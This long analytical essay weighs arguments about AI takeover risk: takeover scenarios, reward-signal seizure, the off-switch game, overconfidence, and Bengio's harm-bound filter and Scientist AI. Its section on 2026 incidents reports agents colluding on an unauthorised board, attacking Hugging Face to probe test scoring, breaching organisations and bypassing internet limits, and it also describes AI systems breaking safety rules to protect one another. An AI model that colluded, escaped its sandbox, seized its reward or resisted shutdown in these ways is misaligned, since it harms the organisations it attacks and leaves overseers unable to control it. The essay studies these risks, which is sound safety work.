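titotal, who works on this kind of calculation professionally, thinks Yudkowsky's scenario would need extensive trial and error. An exact quantum calculation of more than a few atoms would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe, so scientists use approximations and then test the results in a laboratory. No one can guarantee that a better approximation exists for the next problem. He expects every plan for taking over the world to contain steps like this. The tests would take time, some would fail, and people might notice them.

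A better learner would need fewer tests, as in the example of 100 experiments instead of 1,000, and fewer tests are easier to hide. titotal's objection is therefore strong against a plan that succeeds on the first attempt within days, but weaker against a system that spends a few years running tests in a well-equipped laboratory.

Karnofsky's scenario needs no new technology at the start. AI systems could earn money, rent computers and pay or deceive people into helping them, all over the internet. People could try to switch off the machines running these systems, but that becomes harder if the systems have secretly moved to other machines, or if hospitals and power companies rely on them by then. This takes longer than Yudkowsky's scenario and leaves more evidence, but human criminals or companies already do every step.

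### Whether its goals would conflict with ours

The argument that an AI's goals would conflict with ours usually starts from two claims, which *AGI Ruin* calls orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is the claim that a highly intelligent system could in principle have any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't make it kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A system whose only goal is making paperclips would have reason to act against people even without hating them, because they use materials it could turn into paperclips and they might switch it off.

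Bensinger applies the second claim to plans. He considers a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as inventing a fast computer simulation of a human brain. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because plans are more likely to succeed if they collect as many resources as possible and remove possible threats. In his view, the danger comes from the task, and an AI system doesn't need feelings or self-awareness to be dangerous.

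titotal objects that developers don't pick AI systems at random. They test each version and keep the ones that behave well, and a system that screamed insults at its users would not last long. He also thinks that "take over the world" is a ridiculous way to do a reasonably good job of making paperclips in a reasonable time. Only a system that wants the largest possible number of paperclips, at any cost, has a reason to consider it. There are already eight billion general intelligences that find money useful, and hardly any of them try to own everything on the planet.

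Bensinger answers that people are a special case, because evolution gave them complicated machinery that makes them care about one another. Training a model on human writing doesn't necessarily reproduce that machinery, just as a program can predict clouds without resembling one. Good behaviour in tests also doesn't prove good goals, because a developer who keeps the versions that behave well may be keeping some that only appear to have good goals. titotal's objection still shows that conflict doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but neither writer has a way to say how likely conflict is.

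Cohen and colleagues derive a conflict from something more specific, the way developers train systems with rewards. Suppose a system runs a warehouse and its owner sends it a point at the end of each day on which the warehouse is tidy. The system can suppose that the points depend on tidiness, or that they depend on the signal the owner sends, whatever the warehouse looks like. Both explanations fit everything it has seen so far.

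The system could tell the two explanations apart by triggering the signal itself on an untidy day and checking whether it gets a point. Suppose it earns an average of 0.9 points a day, expects to run for 10,000 more days and gives the signal explanation a probability of only 1 percent. If that explanation is correct, controlling the signal would earn an extra 0.1 points a day, or 1,000 in total. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected gain is 10 points. The system would lose at most one day's points by trying the experiment, so it is worth doing. The experiment will also succeed, because the points do arrive through the signal.

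From then on, the system does best by ensuring that nobody can ever interrupt the signal. Some small risk of interruption always remains, and reducing it takes energy and materials that people need. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced system of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

This requires only a low level of learning, since most children would think of pressing the button themselves. But the argument makes six assumptions. The first three are that the system can form human-level hypotheses, that it plans rationally about what is worth learning, and that it isn't strongly biased against the signal explanation. The fourth is that it has little to lose by running the experiment. The fifth is that an achievement is probably possible if nobody can find a theoretical reason to rule it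 out. The last is that a sufficiently advanced system will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest it can win.

That last assumption raises the danger threshold again. A system with human-level hypotheses might have an incentive to control its reward and still lose to the people who object. Cohen doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten humanity's survival, except by helping to create more advanced AI. So the argument sets a low threshold for having a dangerous incentive, but doesn't establish how much more capable a system would have to be to act on that incentive.

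Critics also doubt that a system trained with rewards would care about them. Rewards strengthen some habits and weaken others during training, so a system rewarded for tidying warehouses may end up liking tidy warehouses rather than the rewards. It might know how to get more reward and still not try, much as a monk can know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. Cohen replies that some jobs can't be done well without pursuing the reward, such as playing a series of unfamiliar games in which the score is the only sign of success. This is convincing for those jobs, but it's less clear for a model that first learned to imitate human writing and needed rewards only for later adjustments. Cohen and colleagues discuss imitation and short-term planning as possible ways to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about each.

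### Whether people could correct it in time

Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky argues in the third item of *AGI Ruin* that this stops working once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He also warns that tests on weaker systems may be misleading, since a system clever enough to deceive its developers might behave well until it is sure of winning.

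titotal expects warnings first. An AI system needs both the goal of taking over and the ability to do it, and he thinks the ability is much harder to come by. Most systems with that goal would therefore try and fail. Each failure would frighten people into watching AI systems more closely and spending more on safety, so the next attempt would be harder.

A patient system could avoid giving such a warning by waiting until it was stronger. titotal replies that waiting is risky if other developers are about to release something better. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of success today and would have an 80 percent chance in two years, but there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will have made it irrelevant by then. Waiting gives it only an 8 percent chance, so it has better odds if it attacks now, though it will probably fail.

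One reader pointed out that this may not be much comfort. If the expected rival is also hostile, people get a warning shortly before something stronger attacks them, and if it is friendly, people were nearly safe already. The reader leaves out another possibility titotal raises, that a thousand safe systems of equal strength are ready to stop each hostile one, so no hostile system is ever strong enough to win.

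titotal also doubts that the strongest opponent would be a single general system. The winner of a triathlon would lose a relay race against the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner, because training for three sports means compromising on each. The best AI may turn out to be a team of specialists with a fairly ordinary manager, and people could replace the manager. On the other hand, newer general models have tended to improve at nearly everything at once. A general system can also use specialist programs itself, as a mediocre chess player can with a chess engine.

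People would also have AI tools to defend themselves. A commenter on *The Problem* argues that if systems about as good as people at programming, computer security and other remote work exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world from ours. Defenders could have used the earlier systems to find and repair weaknesses. This depends on how much time they have before AI far surpasses people, and MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long.

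The danger also depends on whether the defenders can trust their tools. Suppose ten companies each have a leading system, and each system has a 20 percent chance of having hostile goals. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are hostile is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the companies all use the same training method, and it either works for every system or fails for every system, the probability is 20 percent. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between AI systems wouldn't help if they have different goals from people and are willing to work together. That seems right if the systems share a training method that fails, but wrong if their chances of being hostile are independent.

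Defence can be harder than attack, even with equally good tools. A new virus can spread around the world in weeks, while testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes months. And the defenders have to keep succeeding as the technology spreads. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do it.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

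The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (26 August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks their main aim was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

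Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July, reported in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A harmful software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can act on the world, at least through computers, without a body or any new technology. The incidents don't show that a system could run a laboratory in secret or keep itself running without human help.

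The Hugging Face attack also partly supports the premise about copies. Hundreds of agents worked together without permission and shared what they found. But around 500 of the 1,200 didn't join in, so even agents from a single developer didn't cooperate like the nine clones in Yudkowsky's story. METR's findings don't show that pooling their messages made the agents better at learning than a good team of human hackers.

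The evidence about goals is mixed. OpenAI's agents did something their developer clearly didn't want, and their efforts to find out how the scoring system worked resemble the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predict. But finding out how a score works is a much smaller step than seizing control of it and fighting off anyone who interferes. Anthropic's models hacked during hacking tests that were badly set up, so human error may explain most of what happened.

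People did correct the systems, but slowly. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public, and Anthropic disclosed its first breach about three months after it happened. A system that could do irreversible damage within a few days would have had enough time. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On 20 September, another of its agents got around limits on internet access during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). These incidents look like titotal's warnings, and developers have reacted to them, though OpenAI's first reaction didn't prevent the next incident.

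None of this tests the premise that learning better than people is what makes a system dangerous, because nobody has shown that these agents did learn better. Human hackers have broken into well-defended companies for decades. The agents' advantages were numbers and persistence, and nobody has reported that they needed to learn more from their evidence than a skilled person would.

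## Whether the middle position creates risks of its own

A risk is specific to the middle position only if it is greater there than both at human level and near the ideal. An intermediate learner could be dangerous simply because it is more capable than people, but a learner closer to the ideal might be more dangerous still. Many familiar dangers are therefore not specific to the middle. For example, the damage a hostile system could do by breaking into computers probably keeps growing with its ability.

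A risk can peak in the middle when one cause of harm grows with ability and another shrinks. As a learner improves, it usually makes fewer mistakes, but it also gains power, so each mistake can do more damage. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Learner | Damage from one serious mistake | Chance of making it | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | 100 | 5% | 5 |
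| Near ideal | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

In this example, the intermediate learner has the highest expected damage. But if its chance of a mistake were 0.1 percent and the near-ideal learner's were 0.05 percent, their expected damage would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the intermediate learner would be the safest of the three. Whether the intermediate learner is the most dangerous therefore depends on how fast power grows and how fast the chance of a mistake falls as learning improves.

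### Powerful planners with mistaken beliefs

A planner that compares more plans is more likely to find one that it badly overrates. Suppose every plan is worth nothing, and a person's estimates of the plans' value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. A person who compares ten plans and picks the one with the highest estimate will expect about 1.5 points from it. Now suppose an AI system makes errors half as large but compares a million plans. It will expect about 2.4 points from its favourite. The AI's estimates are more accurate than the person's, but it overrates its chosen plan by more. An ideal reasoner would know that the highest of a million rough estimates is probably high by chance, and would lower it accordingly.

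*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns of this effect in systems that learn a model of the world and then search the model for good plans. It calls the resulting plans "false treasures" because they work only in the model. This risk meets the definition if a system gets better at searching before it gets better at discounting what it finds.

A learner can also update perfectly and still become confident of something false if the truth isn't among its hypotheses. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones. Say the learner thinks the coin lands heads either 70 or 30 percent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the poker chips, so ten more heads than tails give the 70 percent hypothesis odds of (7/3)^10,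 or almost 4,800 to 1.

A fair coin often produces a difference of that size by chance. After 1,000 flips, there is a 78 percent chance that the learner will be more than 99.9 percent sure of one of its two wrong hypotheses. After a million flips, the chance is about 99 percent. More data makes the learner more confident but no more accurate. If the flips continue long enough, it will keep switching between the two wrong hypotheses.

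A system that updated better than people but was worse at inventing hypotheses could do worse than both people and an ideal reasoner. If a coin landed heads about 500 times in 1,000 flips, a person would suspect it was fair, and an ideal reasoner would have considered that possibility from the start, but the system might never consider it. An intermediate learner can't have this weakness in general, since it learns more from its evidence than the best people do. But it could easily have this weakness in a few fields, and it might fail to identify them.

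### When a system should let people switch it off

Confident mistakes are especially dangerous if they lead a system to ignore the people who supervise it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

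Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts, it can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot thinks the probability that it is good is p. If the robot waits for approval from a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action only if it is good, so the robot can expect 10p. This is 10(1 − p) more than it can expect from acting without waiting, so the robot gains by waiting unless it is completely certain that the action is good.

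Real supervisors make mistakes. If the human is wrong 30 percent of the time, they allow 70 percent of good actions and 30 percent of bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.7 × 10p − 0.3 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 3

The robot does best to act without asking when p is above 0.7, and to switch itself off without asking when p is below 0.3. In general, if the human errs at a rate e, the robot should wait for the human only when p is between e and 1 − e. In this example, the robot stops deferring once it is more confident in the action than in the human's judgement.

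Later work reached similar conclusions. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what an unreliable human wants has less reason to let the human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain always asks and isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the human first sends the robot a signal about their preferences, proves that a robot with an error-prone supervisor will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though, since the robot in the example is still uncertain at p = 0.9 and acts anyway.

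Now suppose the robot gives an action a 90 percent chance of being good when the true chance is 60 percent. It acts and gets 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2 on average, when waiting would have given it 10 × 0.6 − 3 = 3. But if 90 percent is correct, acting gives it 8 and waiting only 6, so it is right to act, even from the human's point of view.

Suppose that 60 percent of the proposed actions are good. A human-level system that puts the chance that an action is good at 65 percent waits and gets 3. An intermediate learner that puts it at 90 percent acts and gets 2. A near-ideal learner either correctly estimates the chance at 60 percent and waits, or has enough evidence to tell the good actions from the bad and could get as much as 6. The intermediate learner does worst, but only because it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If its confidence were justified,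 it would do better than the human-level system.

Even much smaller errors in calibration matter when a failure loses far more than a success gains. If a bad action loses 1,000 points instead of 10, the robot should act without asking only when it is more than 99.57 percent sure. If it is 99.9 percent sure but the true chance of success is 99 percent, it will act and lose 0.1 points on average, when asking would have gained it 3.9.

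The game assumes that the robot wants what the human wants, so it shows a distinctive risk only for well-meaning systems. A system with conflicting goals might resist being switched off even if it were perfectly calibrated, and it would get better at resisting as it became more capable.

### Whether confidence runs ahead of accuracy in practice

The usual training methods may make an AI overconfident. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, a good reasoner takes both seriously. But Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't penalise a system for picking one and ignoring the other. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives some direct evidence. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before the later stages of training, but less closely afterwards. This shows that training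 can damage calibration, but GPT-4 is too old for the result to show how well calibrated current models are.

The forecasting results are more encouraging. AI systems could hardly have caught up with superforecasters if they were badly overconfident about world events, because a forecaster who often says 90 percent and is right in only 60 percent of those cases gets a poor Brier score. But a system that is well calibrated about elections can still be overconfident about its own work.

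The AI safety researcher Tim Hua worries about this possibility. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, he argues that an overconfident system, even one without bad goals, could build a superintelligence or design new institutions that seem safe but turn out to be disastrous.

A commenter replied that any system capable enough to be frightening would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it, which would take little effort because the system only has to lower its estimates. The commenter also doubted that a badly overconfident system could do difficult research, since it would keep wasting effort on approaches that don't work.

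Another commenter disagreed, saying that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. This commenter gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that the first AI systems capable of something dangerous will learn from much less of their evidence than people do, and so be much worse at learning from their mistakes. The commenter's examples of something dangerous included building a more capable successor and major biological engineering.

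The 30 percent is a personal guess about systems that learn poorly but have become powerful in other ways, such as by training on enormous amounts of text. It doesn't apply to intermediate learners, which by definition learn better than people. If the guess is right, the first dangerous systems may have intermediate power but learn less efficiently than people.

An intermediate learner should correct itself quickly if it gets feedback. Suppose that when it is 90 percent confident, it is right about 60 percent of the time. If it compares those two rates using Bayes' theorem, it will typically need only about 22 checked claims to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that it is overconfident. But if it is 99.9 percent confident and right 99 percent of the time, it will need about 490 checked claims, and about five of them will be wrong. Nobody can collect that much feedback when each wrong claim means a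 catastrophe.

The system would have to learn its calibration on safer tasks, and that calibration might not carry over. The first commenter accepted that poor predictions are more plausible in fields with little data, and Hua suggests that systems may be overconfident mainly on tasks that are hard to check. A distinctive risk is probably most likely in these areas, because a very capable system could have an excellent record on everything people can check and still be badly wrong about something they can't.

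### Skills gained after the safety tests

Developers test systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but a system that keeps learning could gain one after release. A simple model shows how this risk might be greatest for systems that learn better than humans but far less well than an ideal reasoner. Suppose there is a fixed amount to learn about some dangerous subject, and each observation teaches a system a fixed share of what it doesn't yet know. The developer tests the system after 1,000 observations, and the system makes another 1,000 before the next test.

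| Share learned per observation | Mastered at the first test | Mastered at the second test | Gain between tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 |
| 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

If a developer tests AIs periodically, one that learns at a middling speed changes the most between tests, when nobody is checking it. The slowest learner gains little in that time, and the fastest has already learned almost everything by the first test, so the developer sees how dangerous it is. This holds only if there is a fixed amount to learn. If new material keeps arriving, the fastest learner may gain the most between tests, and the risk is no longer specific to the middle position.

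The risk is also fairly easy to reduce. If the developer tested the middle learner again after 100 more observations instead of 1,000, it would have gained only 3.5 points. But regular tests aren't enough, because a system can improve suddenly when someone changes the software around it, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. Anyone who tested it only without those features would have seriously underestimated what it could do with them.

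### Behaviour that fits neither model

People predict one another's behaviour from a lifetime of experience with human motives. They can also predict some things about a near-perfect reasoner if they know its goal. For example, someone playing the best chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves it will make. An intermediate learner might be too unlike a person to predict from experience with people, and too unreliable to predict from its goal.

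*AI Safety* (2026) discusses a possible example, peer preservation, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. This puts the rule-breaking system at risk and doesn't seem to help with the task its user set, so no one would expect it from a theory of ideal rationality. But the paper suggests that the systems may have picked up the drive to protect each other by imitating human writing. If so, human psychology gives some reason to expect the behavior, since people often take risks to protect their friends.

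This candidate is the weakest of the four. Strange behaviour isn't harmful in itself, and very weak systems also behave strangely. A near-ideal reasoner would be hard to predict too if nobody knew its goals. There is no good evidence that AI systems become harder to predict as they pass human ability and easier again as they approach the ideal.

### Putting a limit on the chance of harm

A second system could catch confident mistakes by estimating how likely each proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the risky ones. This estimate could also be wrong, so in their 2024 paper Bengio and colleagues look for one that is very unlikely to be too low.

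In one thought experiment, the members of a committee of wise people hold theories that all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If it always uses the most pessimistic estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, but one member with an implausibly pessimistic theory could block everything. The solution is to consider only theories that are plausible enough.

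To do this, the system ranks its theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept.

For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, and give an action a 1, 2 and 60 percent chance of causing harm. With α at 0.1, the system drops the third theory, because 5 percent is less than a tenth of the total, and estimates the risk at 2 percent. With α at 0.04, it keeps all three and estimates the risk at 60 percent. A weighted average would give 4.2 percent.

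The guarantee depends on the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. So if

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system always keeps the true theory, and its estimate is never below the true chance of harm. This is true even if the system's own actions affect what it observes.

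The system has to be extremely cautious. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and the developers want 95 percent assurance, α has to be below 0.00005. If the prior is 2^(−100), as it might be in Solomonoff induction, α has to be below about 4 × 10^(−32), and the system will have to consider some absurdly unlikely theories.

The researchers tested the method in a simple game. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chose one of ten options and received a reward. The reward depended partly on chance and partly on ten hidden yes-or-no facts, which gave 1,024 possible theories. Too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game, so the options with the largest rewards were also the most dangerous. When α was close to 1, the filter rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. Explosions seldom happened when α was close to 0, but the filter blocked almost everything and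 the agent earned very little. At intermediate values of α, the filter did about as well as averaging over all the theories.

Even a perfect estimate of harm doesn't help if people accept too much risk. If an agent takes a 10 percent risk of exploding on each of 25 turns, it has a 93 percent chance of exploding at some point.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list and that the system calculates every probability correctly. A real learner can't be relied on to meet either condition. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem and worry that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the danger estimate. As with the false treasures, an agent that searches a million actions is likely to find one whose danger the filter underestimates. The mathematics is therefore most useful as a target for an intermediate learner,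 but it doesn't show that such a learner would be safe.

### Scientist AI

The 2025 paper proposes a broader design called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. One part generates theories of the world and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. Another part answers questions by averaging over those theories. People could use the system for research, or as a filter that checks actions that other AI systems propose.

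Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be answers. The argument relies on orthogonality, the idea that better inference doesn't by itself produce good goals. A goal requires an arbitrary choice between one outcome and its opposite. For example, two systems with the same knowledge of chess could differ in whether they try to win or lose.

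Evidence can't always settle what a system's instructions mean, either. The 2024 paper describes a case much like the warehouse system's two explanations of its points. As long as the records are accurate, no evidence shows whether a signal means "harm has happened" or only "someone has recorded harm". Neither an ideal reasoner nor an intermediate learner could choose between the two meanings. The researchers propose keeping both theories and treating tampering with the records as a kind of harm.

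Scientist AI would have to approximate probabilities, since no computer can consider every theory. The researchers say that its answers would get closer to the correct ones with more computing power, so it would become safer as it improved. Until then, it could miss a good theory. They compare the problem to finding every mountain in an unseen landscape with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. To guard against smaller errors, it could estimate its own uncertainty and block more actions when it is less sure.

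The more recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attempts a formal safety argument. It reasons that a predictor with a hidden agenda would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the predictors that training could produce would do this, and training would never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, so a predictor with a hidden agenda is unlikely to arise by accident. But the argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the available data, and that conclusion may be wrong.

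The main distinctive risk of an intermediate learner is that people might trust its predictions more than any human expert's while it still made honest mistakes that a near-ideal reasoner wouldn't. *AI Safety* therefore recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and other controls. People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone with a particular goal would do next and then doing it. The 2025 paper proposes using another copy as a filter, but the filter has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and a copy may share that system's mistakes.

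### Why the middle might be safer

An intermediate learner's mistakes could also protect people by causing more of the failed takeover attempts that titotal expects to serve as warnings. Suppose a hostile system has a 20-step plan and gives each step a 99 percent chance of success, when the real chance is 90 percent. It expects the whole plan to have an 82 percent chance of working (0.99^20), but the real chance is 12 percent (0.9^20). The system will probably try and fail. For this reason, a commenter on Hua's note expects more warnings than takeover stories usually include. A near-ideal reasoner would know the real odds and could wait for better ones.

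People can also experiment on a system they can still contain. For example, Hua suggests that developers could leave out one stage of training and see whether the resulting system behaves worse. This might reveal a hidden problem before it causes a disaster. Developers learn less from such an experiment if the system can deceive them, so the best time for this research may be while systems are capable but still make obvious mistakes.

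An intermediate learner could do some of the research too. If it found an error in a safety proof or a weakness in a computer system, people could check the result even when they couldn't have found it themselves. A well-calibrated system might also tell its developers that it doesn't yet know how to make its successor safe and needs more time. Another commenter feared the developers would retrain it until it agreed to continue.

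Overconfidence is more dangerous in an AI that helps build its successor than in one that attempts a takeover. An overconfident hostile system would probably fail, but an overconfident assistant could persuade its developers to build a successor that neither they nor the assistant could control. The developers would rely most on its judgement about the questions they found hardest to check themselves.

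## How quickly gaps in ability have opened

If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks, people would have little time to catch an overconfident system's mistakes. Many people expect a change this fast because of a diagram that Yudkowsky published in 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences). It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a long horizontal line, with the last two almost touching.

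Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and that Einstein may have had only a few minor genetic improvements. The village idiot's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart. In 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram, which places minds on a line by intelligence, and said that Einstein should be way off to the right. Yudkowsky reserves that end for things like a planet-sized computer.

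The essay doesn't discuss time, so to get a forecast from its diagram we also have to assume that distance along the line measures how hard a mind is to build, and that AI moves along the line at a steady pace. In 2023, a reader used these assumptions to make a forecast. If GPT-2 (2019) was about as clever as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was cleverer than the village idiot, AI had covered the long stretch from chimpanzee to village idiot in four years and should cover the short one from village idiot to Einstein within about another year. The reader thought this very unlikely, and no AI as clever as Einstein appeared in 2024.

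### Whether language models refuted the diagram

In 2025 someone on social media called the diagram completely wrong, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. But he pointed out that he had won one of the few clear bets anyone made with him about it, apparently on how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He also said the distance was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

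The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that he had long considered the diagram the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being very wrong about AI. He complained that, as far as he knew, they had never publicly addressed the mistake. Someone objected that the diagram is about how much room there is above Einstein, which language models haven't tested. Shlegeris agreed and said he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, but still believed there was room above Einstein.

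How wrong Yudkowsky was about the timing depends on what he predicted. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. A former MIRI employee recalls a claim that AI would go from almost useless to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. A crossing that takes several years is slow by that standard. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that these predictions were about AI much more advanced than any that exists, so nobody has tested them yet.

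Some of them also think the slow crossing is specific to language models. The internet is full of ordinary people's writing, so a model can quickly learn to imitate an ordinary person, but far less text shows how to think like Einstein. If so, progress should have slowed once models had learned what they could from ordinary text. Another participant in the debate replied that measured progress had not slowed.

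A better explanation may be that AI systems have uneven skills. Chess programs were superhuman at spotting short sequences of moves long before they could beat champions, because their long-term strategy was weak. A program far below human level owes its wins to its strongest skill, but once it nears the top, its opponents exploit its weakest one. Its progress can therefore seem to slow just as it enters the human range.

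### Chess, Go and other games

Chess has the longest record. Players have an Elo rating, which rises when they win and falls when they lose. A player with a 200-point lead can expect about 76 percent of the points in a match, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent. Beginners are rated about 800 and average players about 1,500. The highest rating any human had reached by 2020 was 2,882.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the first complete chess program, from 1957, a rating of about 800, though that figure comes from a graph with no stated source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the record human rating. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating. So computers took about 49 years to cross the human range, gaining an average of 43 rating points a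 year. At that pace, a program needs about nine years to go from winning a quarter of the points in games against a champion to winning three quarters.

By July 2020 the best program had reached 3,558, a rise of 47 points a year since 2006. Programs kept improving at almost the same pace after they passed the best human.

These ratings also don't fit the diagram's proportions. The human range, from 800 to 2,882, is three times as wide as the machines' lead over the best human after 14 years. The human record is about twice as far from the average player's rating as that rating is from a beginner's. However, nobody knows how high a chess rating can go, and there may be much more room to improve on the best humans in science than in a board game.

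Other skills took less time:

| Skill | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The StarCraft and photograph figures come from AI Impacts, and the Go figure comes from Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, but the early records are poor. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the top-ranked player in the world in May 2017. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes AlphaGo as a pretty big leap after decades of fairly gradual improvement.

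Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew a cautious conclusion from such records in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). If narrow AI usually crosses the human range slowly, she expects general AI to take some time too, because combining many gradually improving skills shouldn't produce a sudden jump.

She also suggests why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. People with larger brains tend to be slightly more intelligent, and from this she estimates very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. At that rate, a program would cross the whole human range in about seven doublings, compared with 35 to 70 for an ordinary chess program. The estimate relies on weak correlations and on one writer's guess about how intelligence affects chess ability, so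 it shows only that a much faster crossing is conceivable.

### AlphaZero's four hours

AlphaZero seems to contradict the record of slow progress. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started it with random moves and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of playing against itself. It overtook the champion program for shogi, or Japanese chess, in less than two hours, and an earlier version of AlphaGo in eight.

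A single system can cross the whole range of human chess ability in an afternoon, as AlphaZero did. But by then people had worked on computer chess for 60 years, and other programs had been superhuman for 11. After its full training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. With draws counted as half, its score was 64 percent. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or a little over two years of progress at the usual rate for chess programs.

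The four hours are also misleading, because AlphaZero played its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years. AlphaZero had trained on about 1.2 billion positions, counting any repeats, by the time it overtook Stockfish. A person who studied one position every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost 1,200 years to see that many.

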